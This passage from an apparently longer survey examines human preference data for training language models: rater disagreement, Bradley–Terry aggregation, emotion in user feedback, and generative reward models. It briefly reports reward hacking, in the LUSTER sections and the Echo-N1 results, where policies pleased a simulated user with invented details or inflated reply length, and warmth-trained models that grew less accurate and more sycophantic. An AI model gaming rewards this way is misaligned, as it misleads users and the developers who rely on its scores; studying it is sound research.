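Suppose a filter in the earlier example removes 20 of the 40 people who firmly want B, on the grounds that they disagree with the majority. The split becomes 60 to 20, and the Bradley–Terry gap rises from 0.405 to 1.10, although nobody has changed their mind. A filter based on repeated questions would keep all 40. It would also keep a spammer who always clicks the first answer, unless the researchers reversed the order of the answers when they repeated a question. Statistical models of rater reliability can do better, but they need enough data from the minority. In simulations with one such model, *NUTMEG* (2025), some items had too few minority raters for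 the model to separate meaningful disagreement from spam.

### How much disagreement is sincere

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for the causes of disagreement between raters in two preference datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. They set aside pairs where raters had only slight preferences or saw a tie. Raters still disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. The researchers read samples of these pairs and noted possible causes of the disagreement, sometimes more than one per pair.

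| Possible cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste, not mistakes by raters. In one case, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the two answers were 356 and 53 words long.

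The researchers inferred the causes from the raters' answers and did not ask them to choose again. When two responses differ in length, people with firm tastes may disagree about which is better, but people without an opinion can also use length as an easy way to choose. The study shows that sincere disagreement is a plausible explanation for most of these pairs, but it can't show how many of the raters would have made the same choice a week later.

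### The accuracy ceiling

Developers usually test a reward model by checking how often it correctly predicts human choices that it did not see in training. Split opinion limits this score. If 60% of people choose A, a model that always predicts A is right 60% of the time, and no model that knows only the prompt and the two answers can do better. This limit is the same for all four causes, so a model that scores 60% may be right about what everyone wants, as in the slips case, or wrong about what everyone wants, as in the flattery case.

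Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, found what looks like such a ceiling. They collected 10,794 votes from Chatbot Arena on creative and everyday requests that did not call for technical accuracy. They tested seven reward models that had scored from 59.0% to 84.1% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that mainly tests correctness. On the subjective requests, all seven averaged between 60.0% and 68.7%. Two annotators re-examined 50 of the answer pairs and found both answers acceptable in about 92%.

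Jia and colleagues conclude that people have no unified preferences on such requests. That may be true, but their data contain no repeated votes. If everyone shared the same preferences but made mistakes 30% of the time, the ceiling on the scores would be 70%, and the results could look much the same. Frequent guessing would also lower the scores.

When Jia and colleagues trained a reward model to apply a stated criterion, such as a preference for concise answers, its accuracy rose to about 97%. But GPT-4o had written the criteria after reading both answers, writing one set to favour each answer. The result therefore shows that a reward model can apply a preference once someone describes it, but not that the original voters had that preference.

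Researchers sometimes estimate the ceiling on a model's accuracy from how often people agree. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports, and any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time. The researchers treat this as a practical upper bound. Their model reached 65.7%, so they attribute most of its remaining errors to ambiguous pairs.

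However, the best possible accuracy can be higher than the rate at which two people agree. If 60% of people prefer A and 40% prefer B, two randomly chosen people agree 52% of the time, but predicting A is right 60% of the time. If experts agree 71.4% of the time on average, the best possible accuracy at predicting one expert's choice is between 71% and 83%. It is 71% if experts are unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest, and 83% if every pair divides them to the same degree. The model may therefore have much more room to improve than the researchers suggest.

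*Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026) estimates that at least about a third of the error on GoEmotions, a dataset of texts labelled with emotions, is irreducible, but the exact share depends on the statistical method.

### What one reward learns from a mixed crowd

A reward model trained on many people's choices combines them by some rule, even if its developers never chose one. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out which rule Bradley–Terry training follows. They use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's identity, mood or understanding of the instructions.

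Their central theorem assumes unlimited data and comparisons that cover every pair of answers equally often. Under those conditions, Bradley–Terry ranks answers by their Borda count, a measure named after a voting rule. It is the share of people who prefer an answer to each alternative, averaged over the alternatives. With only two answers, this ranking favours the one the majority prefers, but with three it can put the minority's choice above the majority's.

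Suppose 60 people rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. Everyone regards C as a worse version of B.

| Answer | Preferred to A | Preferred to B | Preferred to C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B now comes first, although 60% of people still prefer A to B. Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to these figures puts B's score about 0.31 above A's, which would mean that 58% of people prefer B. The order changed because the data included a poor imitation of B, even though nobody's opinion of A or B changed. The ranking can therefore depend on which other answers developers happened to sample.

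People can also exploit this rule. If the 60 people who want A pretended to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 40% and A would come first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters who understand this have a reason to misreport their preferences.

The rule also doesn't account for how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot that learns from its users whether to mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users have high incomes, find the information slightly annoying and lose 1 point each, while the other 20% gain 20 points each. Mentioning the grant then benefits users by 3.2 points on average. But 80% of the labels are against mentioning it, so the fitted Bradley–Terry score is 1.39 higher for leaving it out.

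Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry still ranks answers by their average value to people if the hidden context adds the same kind of random variation to every answer independently. Ordinary slips can fit this description. In the slips example, the reward model puts A first, although the gap is too small. Hidden context can distort the ranking when an answer matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, in general, no method can recover the average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data, because a choice between two answers doesn't record how much the choice matters to the person making it.

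Developers lose information if they keep only the majority's choice for each pair, because a 60:40 split then looks unanimous. If they keep every label, a unanimous vote produces a large gap between the two answers' rewards, and an even split produces a gap of zero. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) is therefore too broad in describing aggregated reward models in general as unable to distinguish full agreement from an even split. However, the gap would also be zero if people didn't care which answer they got.

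Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the effect of hidden context on real data. In a dataset from Anthropic, raters had judged some pairs of answers by which was more helpful and others by which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on all the pairs without indicating which instruction applied to each. When given a safe and a harmful answer to a jailbreak prompt, this model scored the harmful one higher 25.1% of the time. The rate was 52.4% for a model trained only on the helpfulness labels and 3.7% for one trained only on the harmlessness labels. But the harmlessness model was no better than chance at predicting which answer raters would find more helpful.

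## Emotion in feedback

Emotion enters feedback in three ways. A rater's mood is a form of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call hidden context. An answer can also cause a feeling, such as relief or irritation, and people can express emotion in words or emoji.

### Mood, reaction and expression

The user who replied "ugh, way too long, but thanks I guess" may already have been in a bad mood because the project was late and somebody had to tell the manager. The five paragraphs may then have caused a separate reaction, such as irritation at the length or relief at having a draft at all. The log contains only the user's expression of emotion, "ugh" and "thanks I guess".

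Only the reaction is directly about the answer. The user's mood would have been the same whatever the model wrote. The expression depends partly on the reaction, but also on the mood, how the user normally writes and whether they bother to be polite to software. Another user just as annoyed might have typed "shorter please". An emoji gives a reader even less information.

Mood distorts a preference pair less than a reaction to one answer. If a bad mood takes a point off everything, both answers lose a point and the gap between them stays the same. Bradley–Terry and DPO use only the gap, so the mood has no effect. The user with the status email saw only one answer, so the same mood could turn mild approval into a complaint. Over many users, moods would average out if good and bad answers reached people in similar moods, but that may not happen, since people could well bring their hardest requests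 when under the most pressure.

When raters compare answers, their mood matters if it changes which kind of answer they prefer, or if it makes them careless and so more likely to make mistakes. A change in preference is more serious if many raters' preferences change in the same direction.

### From a rater's mood to the reward

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, argue that the work or outside pressures could cause a "rater state shift" in paid raters. This is a sustained, systematic change in a rater's current condition, which includes emotion, attention and self-control. The shift becomes a confound when a label reflects the rater's state instead of a stable judgement of the answers. These confounds may be correlated across raters who share an employer, a schedule and a stream of distressing material.

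The argument has five steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Feelings affect how people judge things | Psychological research supports this in general, but not for raters comparing chatbot answers |
| Working conditions put raters under strain | Well documented for content moderation and safety labelling, with little direct evidence for preference ranking |
| Strain makes raters favour a particular kind of answer | No direct evidence |
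| The shift survives averaging over many raters | Follows mathematically if the previous step is true |
| The reward model learns the shift and the policy amplifies it | Follows under simplifying assumptions, but nobody has measured it for rater mood |

For the third step, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that strained raters prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, validate them unconditionally and are slow to offer advice. They base this on attachment theory, which holds that distressed people seek closeness and safety. Their guess is plausible, but a rater tired from reading many conversations about grief might equally lose patience with comforting language and prefer an answer that gets to the point.

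Suppose raters would normally choose a comforting answer over a plain one half the time. If 20% of the labels come from strained raters, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer, its overall share rises by 3 points (0.20 × 0.15), to 53%. A reward model that fits this share exactly would score the comforting answer 0.12 higher than the plain one.

The policy can magnify that gap. Under the formula for the best possible policy, a reward difference of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer by e^(0.12/β). If the comforting answer started out as likely as its rival, it becomes about 3.3 times as likely when β is 0.1, but only about 1.3 times as likely when β is 0.5. The formula magnifies every small difference in reward, including differences that reflect what raters sincerely want.

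Correlation between raters makes the shift harder to measure, but not larger. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between labels within a group. Their labels carry about as much information as labels from 48 independent raters. Nobody has measured the real correlation among preference raters.

If strain shifts how raters label responses, the usual accuracy test would not reveal it, because a reward model that has learned the shift will score well on labels from the same strained raters. Asking raters the same question three days later would reveal the effect of a passing bad mood, but not of strain that lasts for months.

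The most direct test would check whether a rater's preference for comforting answers grows with exposure to distressing material. Outsiders can't run it on existing data because companies keep rater-level records private. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk plan a pilot on three public versions of Tülu 3 8B, saved at different stages of training. It would check whether their measures of comforting language work, but could not show that raters' moods caused any difference. The hypothesis has a clear mechanism, but its central step has not yet been tested, and they state that the size of the effect in real systems is unknown.

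### Emotion in developers' prompts

Users' moods raise a similar problem, but developers can collect far more of what users write. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) tested whether the emotion in programmers' messages could show their satisfaction with a coding assistant used inside Google. They sampled 372 programmers who had each made more than 10 requests over nine weeks. Together, the programmers had about 6,300 conversations and sent about 36,000 messages.

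Nam and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, to rate the sentiment of each developer message after the first on a five-point scale from extremely negative to extremely positive. They treated each rating as a judgement of the assistant's previous answer. The model often classified pasted error logs as angry, so the researchers used a second prompt to separate the developer's words from the log in every message rated negative, and scored only the developer's words.

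About 7% of all messages were classified as negative and 1% as positive. Developers used the assistant's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on only 0.6% of messages, so sentiment gave a signal more than 13 times as often.

Nam and colleagues checked the accuracy of the automatic sentiment labels in two ways. First, two of them read a sample of messages in context and labelled the sentiment by hand. The automatic label matched theirs in 75% of cases overall and in 85% of negative ones. Second, they compared the emotion the model detected with the developer's thumbs rating in the 32 messages that had both, and found that the two were related more closely than chance would explain.

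The manual check mainly shows that a language model and a human reader interpret the words in similar ways, not that either correctly identified what the developer felt. The label can be compared with the developer's own judgement for only the 32 messages with a thumbs rating, which is a very small sample. Saito and colleagues got weak results when they compared detection with users' own reports, which is a reason for caution.

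Sentiment was also only weakly related to whether people kept using the tool. The correlation between a developer's average sentiment in the first four weeks and returning in the next four was 0.15, which accounts for about 2% of the variation. Negative conversations had around 10 messages, compared with 6 for positive ones and 4 for neutral ones. Poor answers may force people to keep trying, or hard problems may make conversations both longer and more negative.

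Nam and colleagues point out that stress and personality affect what developers write, and that a correct answer can frustrate a developer who doesn't understand it. They recommend the signal mainly for finding conversations to review. They also suggest using it to select training data, which is riskier because a mistaken label would influence the model, whereas in a review it would only waste a few minutes of a researcher's time.

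### Frustration in the voice

Tone of voice could clarify some feedback that is ambiguous in text, for example whether a user who says "Thanks I guess" is grateful or exasperated. But Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, found that current models miss mild frustration in a voice unless the words express it too.

One study used four recordings of each of 353 questions and tasks, combining neutral or frustrated wording with a neutral or frustrated synthetic voice. Eight models that process audio directly were asked to ignore the content and label the tone as neutral or frustrated. When the wording was neutral and the voice frustrated, no model labelled more than 3.1% of the recordings as frustrated. When the wording was frustrated and the voice neutral, the models wrongly labelled 40–75% of the recordings as frustrated.

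Ten people did somewhat better than the eight models on short excerpts. They were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 48–50% for the models and 50% for guessing. They recognized 56% of the frustrated voices but also mistook 25% of the neutral ones for frustrated.

The models can recognise some emotion in speech. Seven of the eight recognised strong anger performed by actors in 73–100% of recordings. Luo and colleagues also examined the internal states of two models whose weights are public. In the part of the model that processes sound, a simple classifier could tell which of two recordings had the frustrated voice 67–69% of the time. Some of this information was lost by the point where the model produces its answer, and the classifier's accuracy fell to 61% for one model and 54%, about chance, for the other.

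A developer who used such a model to label spoken feedback would therefore get roughly the same labels as from the transcript alone. For example, the model would probably label a weary "thanks" as gratitude. However, the study covers only mild frustration in synthetic English speech, and real users may sound more obviously annoyed.

### When a better result feels worse

Users' reactions might be a poor measure of how much an answer helped, even if a developer could read them perfectly. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues, 2026) describes a Microsoft Research experiment in which a writing assistant led to better work but got lower ratings.

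The 297 participants each wrote two workplace briefs with help from GPT-5.3, one about a four-day week for city employees and one about hybrid working. Half had an ordinary chat window next to an editable document. For the first brief, the other half also had panels for specifying the reader, message and goal, and then choosing an approach and structure, before the assistant wrote a draft. Everyone wrote the second brief without the panels.

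| First brief | Ordinary assistant | Assistant with panels |
|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 16 minutes | 28 minutes |
| Workload (1–10) | 3.96 | 4.71 |
| Stress, irritation or discouragement (1–10) | 2.59 | 3.59 |
| Remembered the topic three days later | 46% | 65% |

An LLM judge scored the briefs written with the panels 0.09 points higher on a scale from 1 to 4. But the people who used the panels rated the assistant 0.34 points less helpful on a five-point scale and felt less in control. On the second brief, when nobody had the panels, people who had used them earlier still scored 0.07 points higher and took no longer than the others.

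A developer who chose between the two assistants by their helpfulness ratings would pick the one that produced slightly worse briefs. The ratings may still be right, because the panels added more than 11 minutes to the task for a small gain in quality, and someone in a hurry could reasonably call that less helpful. Participants also rated the assistant without seeing what they would have written with the other version, so they knew how much effort the panels took but not how much the panels improved their briefs.

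The size of the gain is uncertain too. The judge's scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. Human raters who scored a subset of 107 briefs found a much larger advantage for the panels on the first task (0.44 points) than the judge did, but only the human raters saw the original formatting. The researchers had not registered their analysis in advance, and only 159 people returned for the memory test.

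A flattering assistant doesn't necessarily lead to worse work. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) reports a study in which people revised drafts with feedback from one of four assistants: an objective one, an ordinary one, and two that were sycophantic (inclined to flatter and agree) to different degrees. People with the objective assistant added about 15 words on average, compared with 7 to 9 in the other groups. The quality of the final text did not differ significantly between groups, though the estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small difference.

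### Rewarding positive sentiment

Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, tested using the user's emotion as the reward. Their system, LUSTER, helps users find information and make bookings through conversation. They built it on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and trained it with a simulated user.

At each turn, the system produced several possible replies, and the simulated user reacted to each one with an emotion. A positive emotion scored +1, a neutral one 0 and a negative one −1. Training made a reply more likely if its score was above the average for that turn. A separate reward depended on whether the whole conversation achieved the user's goal.

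The researchers compared five versions, each over 3,000 simulated conversations. Sentiment is the average of the same scores, from −1 to +1. Errors are details that a reply left out of, or added to, what the system had decided to say.

| Training | Task success | Sentiment | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation, without emotion labels | 54.4% | 0.327 | 1.69% |
| Imitation, with emotion labels | 54.7% | 0.342 | 1.50% |
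| The same, plus a sentiment reward | 49.0% | 0.404 | 2.19% |
| The same, plus a success reward | 56.9% | 0.339 | 1.89% |
| The same, plus both rewards | 58.0% | 0.352 | 1.71% |

Using the sentiment reward alone produced the most positive sentiment in simulated users but the fewest completed tasks. Feng and colleagues suggest that a reply can please the simulated user even when it contains invented or incomplete information, which would be a form of reward hacking. Using both rewards improved sentiment less but produced the highest task success.

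Most of the gain in task success seems to come from rewarding success. Adding the sentiment reward raised the success rate only from 56.9% to 58.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 3,000 conversations per version. The sentiment reward may also have reduced errors, which fell from 1.89% to 1.71%.

The drop in task success did not recur when the researchers repeated the experiment with another small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sentiment reward alone raised success from 47.5% to 49.8%, although errors rose again, from 1.38% to 1.79%.

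Real people who tried the version with both rewards rated their feelings afterwards at 4.22 out of 5, and said the system had given them everything they needed in 91% of cases. For the version trained without emotion, the figures were 4.05 and 88%. With about 100 ratings for each version, the difference in success could be due to chance. Real people never tried the version with only a sentiment reward, so the clearest evidence of harm comes from a simulated user's emotions. A later section covers live products, including Meta's use of Love reactions and an update to GPT-4o.

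### Warmth and accuracy

If people react well to kind answers, training on their reactions could make a model warmer. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) studied how a warmer style affects accuracy. They rewrote 3,667 replies from real chatbot conversations to sound warmer while keeping the same content. They then trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies.

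The warm models made more mistakes on questions with checkable answers. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on questions about common misconceptions, 5.2 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase for these plain questions in the 2025 paper was 7.4 points. This is below the range of 10 to 30 points given in its abstract and in the abstract of the version published in Nature in 2026, *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*.

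Ibrahim and colleagues also added personal remarks to the questions. In their analysis of individual emotions, the warm models' error rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than the originals' on plain questions and 11.9 points higher when the user expressed sadness. Anger and happiness made no significant difference. When the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the gap was 11 points.

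Several checks suggest that warmth itself caused the increase in errors. The researchers trained two of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style, and these models stayed about as accurate as the originals or became more accurate. Instructing a model to be warm, without any training, also increased errors, though less consistently. The warm models mostly kept their scores on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

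The training used imitation, with no ratings or user reactions, so the study doesn't show that human feedback makes models warm. It also doesn't show whether a sad user would prefer the warm answer after learning it was wrong.

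## Generative reward models and divided judgements

If 60 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, a scalar reward model trained with the Bradley–Terry loss keeps that information as a score gap of 0.405, which corresponds to a 60% chance of choosing A. A generative reward model usually loses this information during training because of how developers reward its verdicts, so improving its written assessments would not help.

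### Why training removes the split

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *S2J*, describe the usual reward for training these models with reinforcement learning, which is 1 if the verdict matches the preference label and 0 otherwise. Suppose 60% of the labels for a pair favour A, and the model gives the verdict A with probability p. The verdict and the label are both A with probability 0.6p and both B with probability 0.4(1 − p), so the expected reward is

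0.6p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.4 + 0.2p

The average reward is highest at p = 1, when the model always answers A. A model that copied the split and answered A 60% of the time would earn 0.52 on average, while one that always answered A would earn 0.60. CAMEL's rewards of +1 and −1 have the same effect. Even with a 51:49 split, always giving the majority answer earns the most, though training would move the model towards it more slowly.

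*Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) describes the same tendency in language models generally. Training for the highest average reward can put most of a model's probability on a single output, and a right-or-wrong reward encourages the model to guess when it is uncertain.

Many datasets have only one label per pair, so they cannot show a 60:40 split on any single pair. The derivation then applies to groups of comparisons that the model cannot tell apart, such as many similar choices between a brief answer and a thorough one. Developers may also remove contested pairs before training. Sun and colleagues took their subjective examples from HelpSteer3, whose labels come from consistent judgements by several people.

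A different reward preserves the split. Let the model write a number q, its estimate of the share of people who prefer A. Count a label for A as 1 and a label for B as 0, and set the reward to 1 minus the squared difference between q and the label. The expected reward is then

1 − 0.6(1 − q)² − 0.4q² = 0.4 + 1.2q − q²

The expected reward is highest at q = 0.6. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) prove more generally that reporting the true share, whatever it is, maximizes the expected reward, and that random variation in the reported number lowers it.

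| Probability of answering A, or reported share | Expected reward for matching labels | Expected squared-error reward |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.76 |
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Developers would have to change the model's output as well as the reward. If the model can only write "A" or "B", then q is always 1 or 0, and the squared-error reward is again 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch.

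Reinforcement learning causes this problem, and other ways of training a generative reward model avoid it. When developers train a model to predict the label as its next token, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that label. If 60% of the labels are A and 40% are B, the average loss is lowest when the model gives A a probability of 60%. A model trained this way and then with reinforcement learning can therefore learn the split and later lose it. Accuracy tests would not reveal the change, because a model that always answers A gets the highest possible accuracy on these labels.

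When a reward model treats a divided judgement as certain, the policy trained on it also strongly favours one answer. Suppose 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer B. If the rewards are these shares, they differ by 0.2, but if A earns 1 and B earns 0, they differ by 1. Under the formula for the best possible policy, with β at 0.1, a difference of 0.2 multiplies the odds of A by about 7, while a difference of 1 multiplies them by about 22,000. With the larger difference, the policy would almost never produce B, even though 40% of people prefer it.

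### What a drift penalty changes

Developers can apply the KL penalty to the reward model's own training, which limits how far its verdicts move from the starting model's. For a single verdict on the 60:40 pair, the best odds of answering A are the starting model's odds multiplied by e^(0.2/β). The table shows the result for a starting model that answers A half the time.

| Share of people who prefer A | Verdict A with β = 0.001 | With β = 0.1 | With β = 0.5 |
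|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100% | 88% | 60% |
| 80% | 100% | 99.8% | 77% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

With β at 0.5, the penalty seems to recover the 60:40 split, but this depends on the starting model. If the starting model had answered A 80% of the time, the trained model would do so 86% of the time. The penalty keeps part of the starting model's leaning, which may be unrelated to how people divide. It also leaves the model too uncertain when people are unanimous.

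In practice β can be much smaller. *Echo-N1* (Zhang, Sun et al., 2025) used 0.001 to train a generative reward model for empathy. In the example above, that value would multiply the odds by e^200, so the penalty would effectively impose no restraint. Real models would probably end up less certain than the formula suggests, because the penalty covers the whole written assessment and developers usually stop training before the model reaches the optimum.

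### What a confident verdict means

Zhu and colleagues show that the probabilities behind a verdict can still indicate whether it is likely to be right. Their reward model, CAMEL, first gives its verdict as a single letter, and they measure its confidence as the gap between the log-probabilities of "A" and "B". On 80,000 preference pairs, Qwen3-14B without further training was right more often when this gap was larger. CAMEL therefore accepts its first verdict if the gap is at least 5, which means the chosen letter has a probability of at least 99.3%, and writes a reflection otherwise.

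This selective version averaged 81.1% on the three benchmarks. It kept about 70% of the gain from reflecting every time while generating less text, so the gap is a good guide to where extra computing time will help.

Part of the problem in the derivation also does not apply to CAMEL's first verdict. Zhu and colleagues made two copies of each training example, one with the first verdict fixed as A and one with it fixed as B, and rewarded only what the model wrote afterwards. The reward therefore did not directly push the first verdict towards certainty, and confidence in that verdict fell during training.

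However, low confidence doesn't show that people disagree, because the comparison may have a right answer that is hard to find. Zhu and colleagues measured correctness against single labels, which can't separate these comparisons from ones that depend on taste. Reflection gave a net gain of 1,233 correct verdicts on RM-Bench, so the model could work out the right answer for many of its errors there. When people split 60:40 on a pair, more reflection can't determine which answer is better, and a firm final verdict would hide a split that the first verdict may have shown.

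Li and colleagues tested more directly whether verdict probabilities match vote shares, using two small language models and 1,000 comparisons with ten votes each. The errors below are root-mean-square differences between predicted and actual shares, in percentage points.

| Method | Error, Gemma-2-9B | Error, Qwen-2.5-7B | Agreement with majority, Gemma | Agreement with majority, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
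| Probability of the verdict token | 34 | 42 | 81% | 74% |
| Share of 30 sampled verdicts | 35 | 43 | 79% | 73% |
| Token probability, rescaled | 29 | 34 | 81% | 74% |
| Trained with the squared-error reward | 28 | 30 | 87% | 86% |

The untrained models' token probabilities were poor estimates of the vote share, and sampling 30 verdicts gave no better estimates. Rescaling is a simple correction that divides the model's raw scores for A and B by a constant fitted on other comparisons. For Gemma, it removed most of the error that training removed, which suggests that the raw probabilities were wrong mainly because they were too extreme. Training with the squared-error reward also made both models better at predicting the majority's choice.

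The training set had 50,000 comparisons with one vote each, so the model learned vote shares without ever seeing repeated votes on the same pair. Li and colleagues also used imitation training on 5,000 comparisons with ten votes each, which cost the same to label, and Gemma's error was then 31 points. On a fixed budget, more comparisons may help more than repeated votes, although the two training methods also differed.

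All the votes came from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Li and colleagues told to play randomly chosen personas. The experiment therefore shows that the reward can recover a known distribution of votes, but not that real people's votes would be distributed similarly. The main comparison also has no model trained with the usual reward for matching labels, so it doesn't measure how much of the split in votes would have been lost under that reward.

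*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that when uncertainty is genuine, the correct target is the distribution of labels. That fits people who firmly disagree, but even a perfect estimate of the distribution may be the wrong target when some labels are mistakes. If all 100 people want A but 40 choose B by mistake, a model that predicts 60% for A has learned their mistakes as if they were real disagreement.

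### Whether reasoning helps

A written assessment could help a model consider why people might disagree, or it could lead the model to favour one side. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three tasks: detecting hate speech, classifying emotions and judging the helpfulness of chatbot answers. The models had to predict what share of people would give a particular label.

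The researchers compared DeepSeek-R1 models with chat models built on the same base models. R1 was trained using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks the answer. The chat models were trained on human feedback, and the researchers ran them with and without chain-of-thought, an instruction to reason step by step before answering. They tested five model sizes, prompts with and without worked examples, and two ways of obtaining the share, for a total of 60 setups.

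On contested items, where the minority made up between a third and a half of the labels, the R1 models came closer than the chat models to the split in the human labels in only 18% of 50 matched comparisons. Chain-of-thought improved the chat models' predictions in 70% of comparisons. The table gives the average error on contested items, in percentage points, across all datasets and model sizes.

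| Model | Without worked examples | With worked examples |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model, direct answer | 26.0 | 24.3 |
| Chat model, chain-of-thought | 21.1 | 23.8 |
| R1 model | 24.6 | 26.4 |

The averages are less unfavourable to R1 than the 18% figure. R1 models, which reason at length, did worse than chat models that reasoned step by step, but when prompts contained no worked examples, they did slightly better than chat models that answered directly.

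None of the methods did well. On contested items the true share is always between 33% and 67%, so always predicting 50% would never be off by more than 17 points. Every average error in the table is larger than that. The models were also poor at identifying contested items. On a random sample of HelpSteer2 preferences, without worked examples, the correlation between predicted and actual disagreement averaged 0.18 for chat models with chain-of-thought and 0.14 for R1 models.

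In 98% of 120 comparisons on contested items, the percentages that models stated were closer to the human shares than the results of ten sampled verdicts. Sampling was better at identifying the majority label. Ni and colleagues conclude that predicting the majority and predicting disagreement are different tasks.

To look for a cause, the researchers read 40 cases in which R1 and its chat counterpart, DeepSeek-V3, gave different predictions. In 85% of these cases, R1's output focused on the labelling guidelines and treated them as if everyone would apply them in the same way, while DeepSeek-V3's output took account of people's different backgrounds. This is consistent with R1's training on problems that have one right answer. But the study cannot show that the verifiable rewards caused the difference, because it compared finished models whose training also differed in other ways, and the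 smaller R1 models had been trained to imitate R1's output.

A later study, *Decoupling the Effect of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Chen, Hull and colleagues, 2026), had more favourable results. It tested seven reasoning models on questions about what a short text implies, each answered by 100 people, and compared each model's answer probabilities before and after it reasoned. Reasoning brought the probabilities closer to the distribution of human answers in 19 of 21 combinations of model and dataset.

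Chen and colleagues then gave each model the reasoning written by the others. On one dataset, the choice of reasoning text explained 99% of the variation in accuracy but only 9% of the variation in how closely the models' probabilities matched people's answers. The choice of model reading the text explained 83% of the variation in this match. They conclude that reasoning determines which answer a model ranks first, while how it spreads probability over the other answers depends mostly on what it had already learned.

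The two results are compatible, because Chen and colleagues compared each model with itself, while Ni and colleagues compared R1 models with chat models. A model trained to reason first may also do unusually badly when it has to answer immediately, which would make the improvement look larger. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) similarly summarises other research as showing that the distributions language models produce only partly match human disagreement and vary between models.

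### Judging human-likeness and empathy

Zhang and colleagues at the company NatureSelect trained the chatbot Echo-N1 to be an emotionally supportive companion. Its training needed one reward for sounding human and another for empathy. The team first tried leading models of late 2025 as judges, then trained their own generative reward models.

The human-likeness task was to decide whether a person or a machine had written a message. As judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 42% of the time, GPT-5 44% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 51%. A reward model trained for the task scored 91% on isolated messages, and another that also saw the conversation scored 89%. Each message has a known author, so the judges' low scores reflect a lack of skill rather than divided opinion.

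The more accurate of the two models was worse to train against. The model that ignored the conversation caught 91% of a set of especially deceptive machine-written messages, but the policy trained against it learned to write natural-sounding replies that made little sense in context. The other model caught only 31% of the messages, yet it was the only one the team found usable for training.

People are more likely to disagree about empathy. Zhang and colleagues point out that an avoidant user may find a reply intrusive while a more expressive user finds the same reply natural. They therefore trained a reward model that infers a profile of the user from the conversation and then chooses the reply that suits that person better. They do not rely on what users say they like, because someone who normally enjoys enthusiastic replies may want calm, practical advice when stressed.

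To create the training data, Gemini inferred each user's preferences and wrote five replies of different quality. The conversation's original annotator then checked the results, because the team thought other annotators would tend to judge by their own tastes.

The table shows how often each model chose the preferred reply. The generative models had to choose correctly in both orders, a requirement that doesn't apply to the scalar model.

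| Model | Replies like those in training | Replies from another chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| WorldPM, scalar, trained on the same data | 98.0% | 78.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, very long prompt | 88.8% | 92.0% |
| Empathy reward model, 32B | 93.3% | 69.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, before this training | 77.7% | 56.6% |

Training helped, but the generative empathy model did much worse on replies from an unfamiliar chatbot, and the scalar model beat it on both tests. The generative model did better when the team used the two models to train policies. With the scalar model, replies quickly grew to the maximum allowed length whatever their content, a clear case of reward hacking. The preferred replies in that model's training data were usually longer. With the generative model, the reward rose steadily and reply length did not grow uncontrollably.

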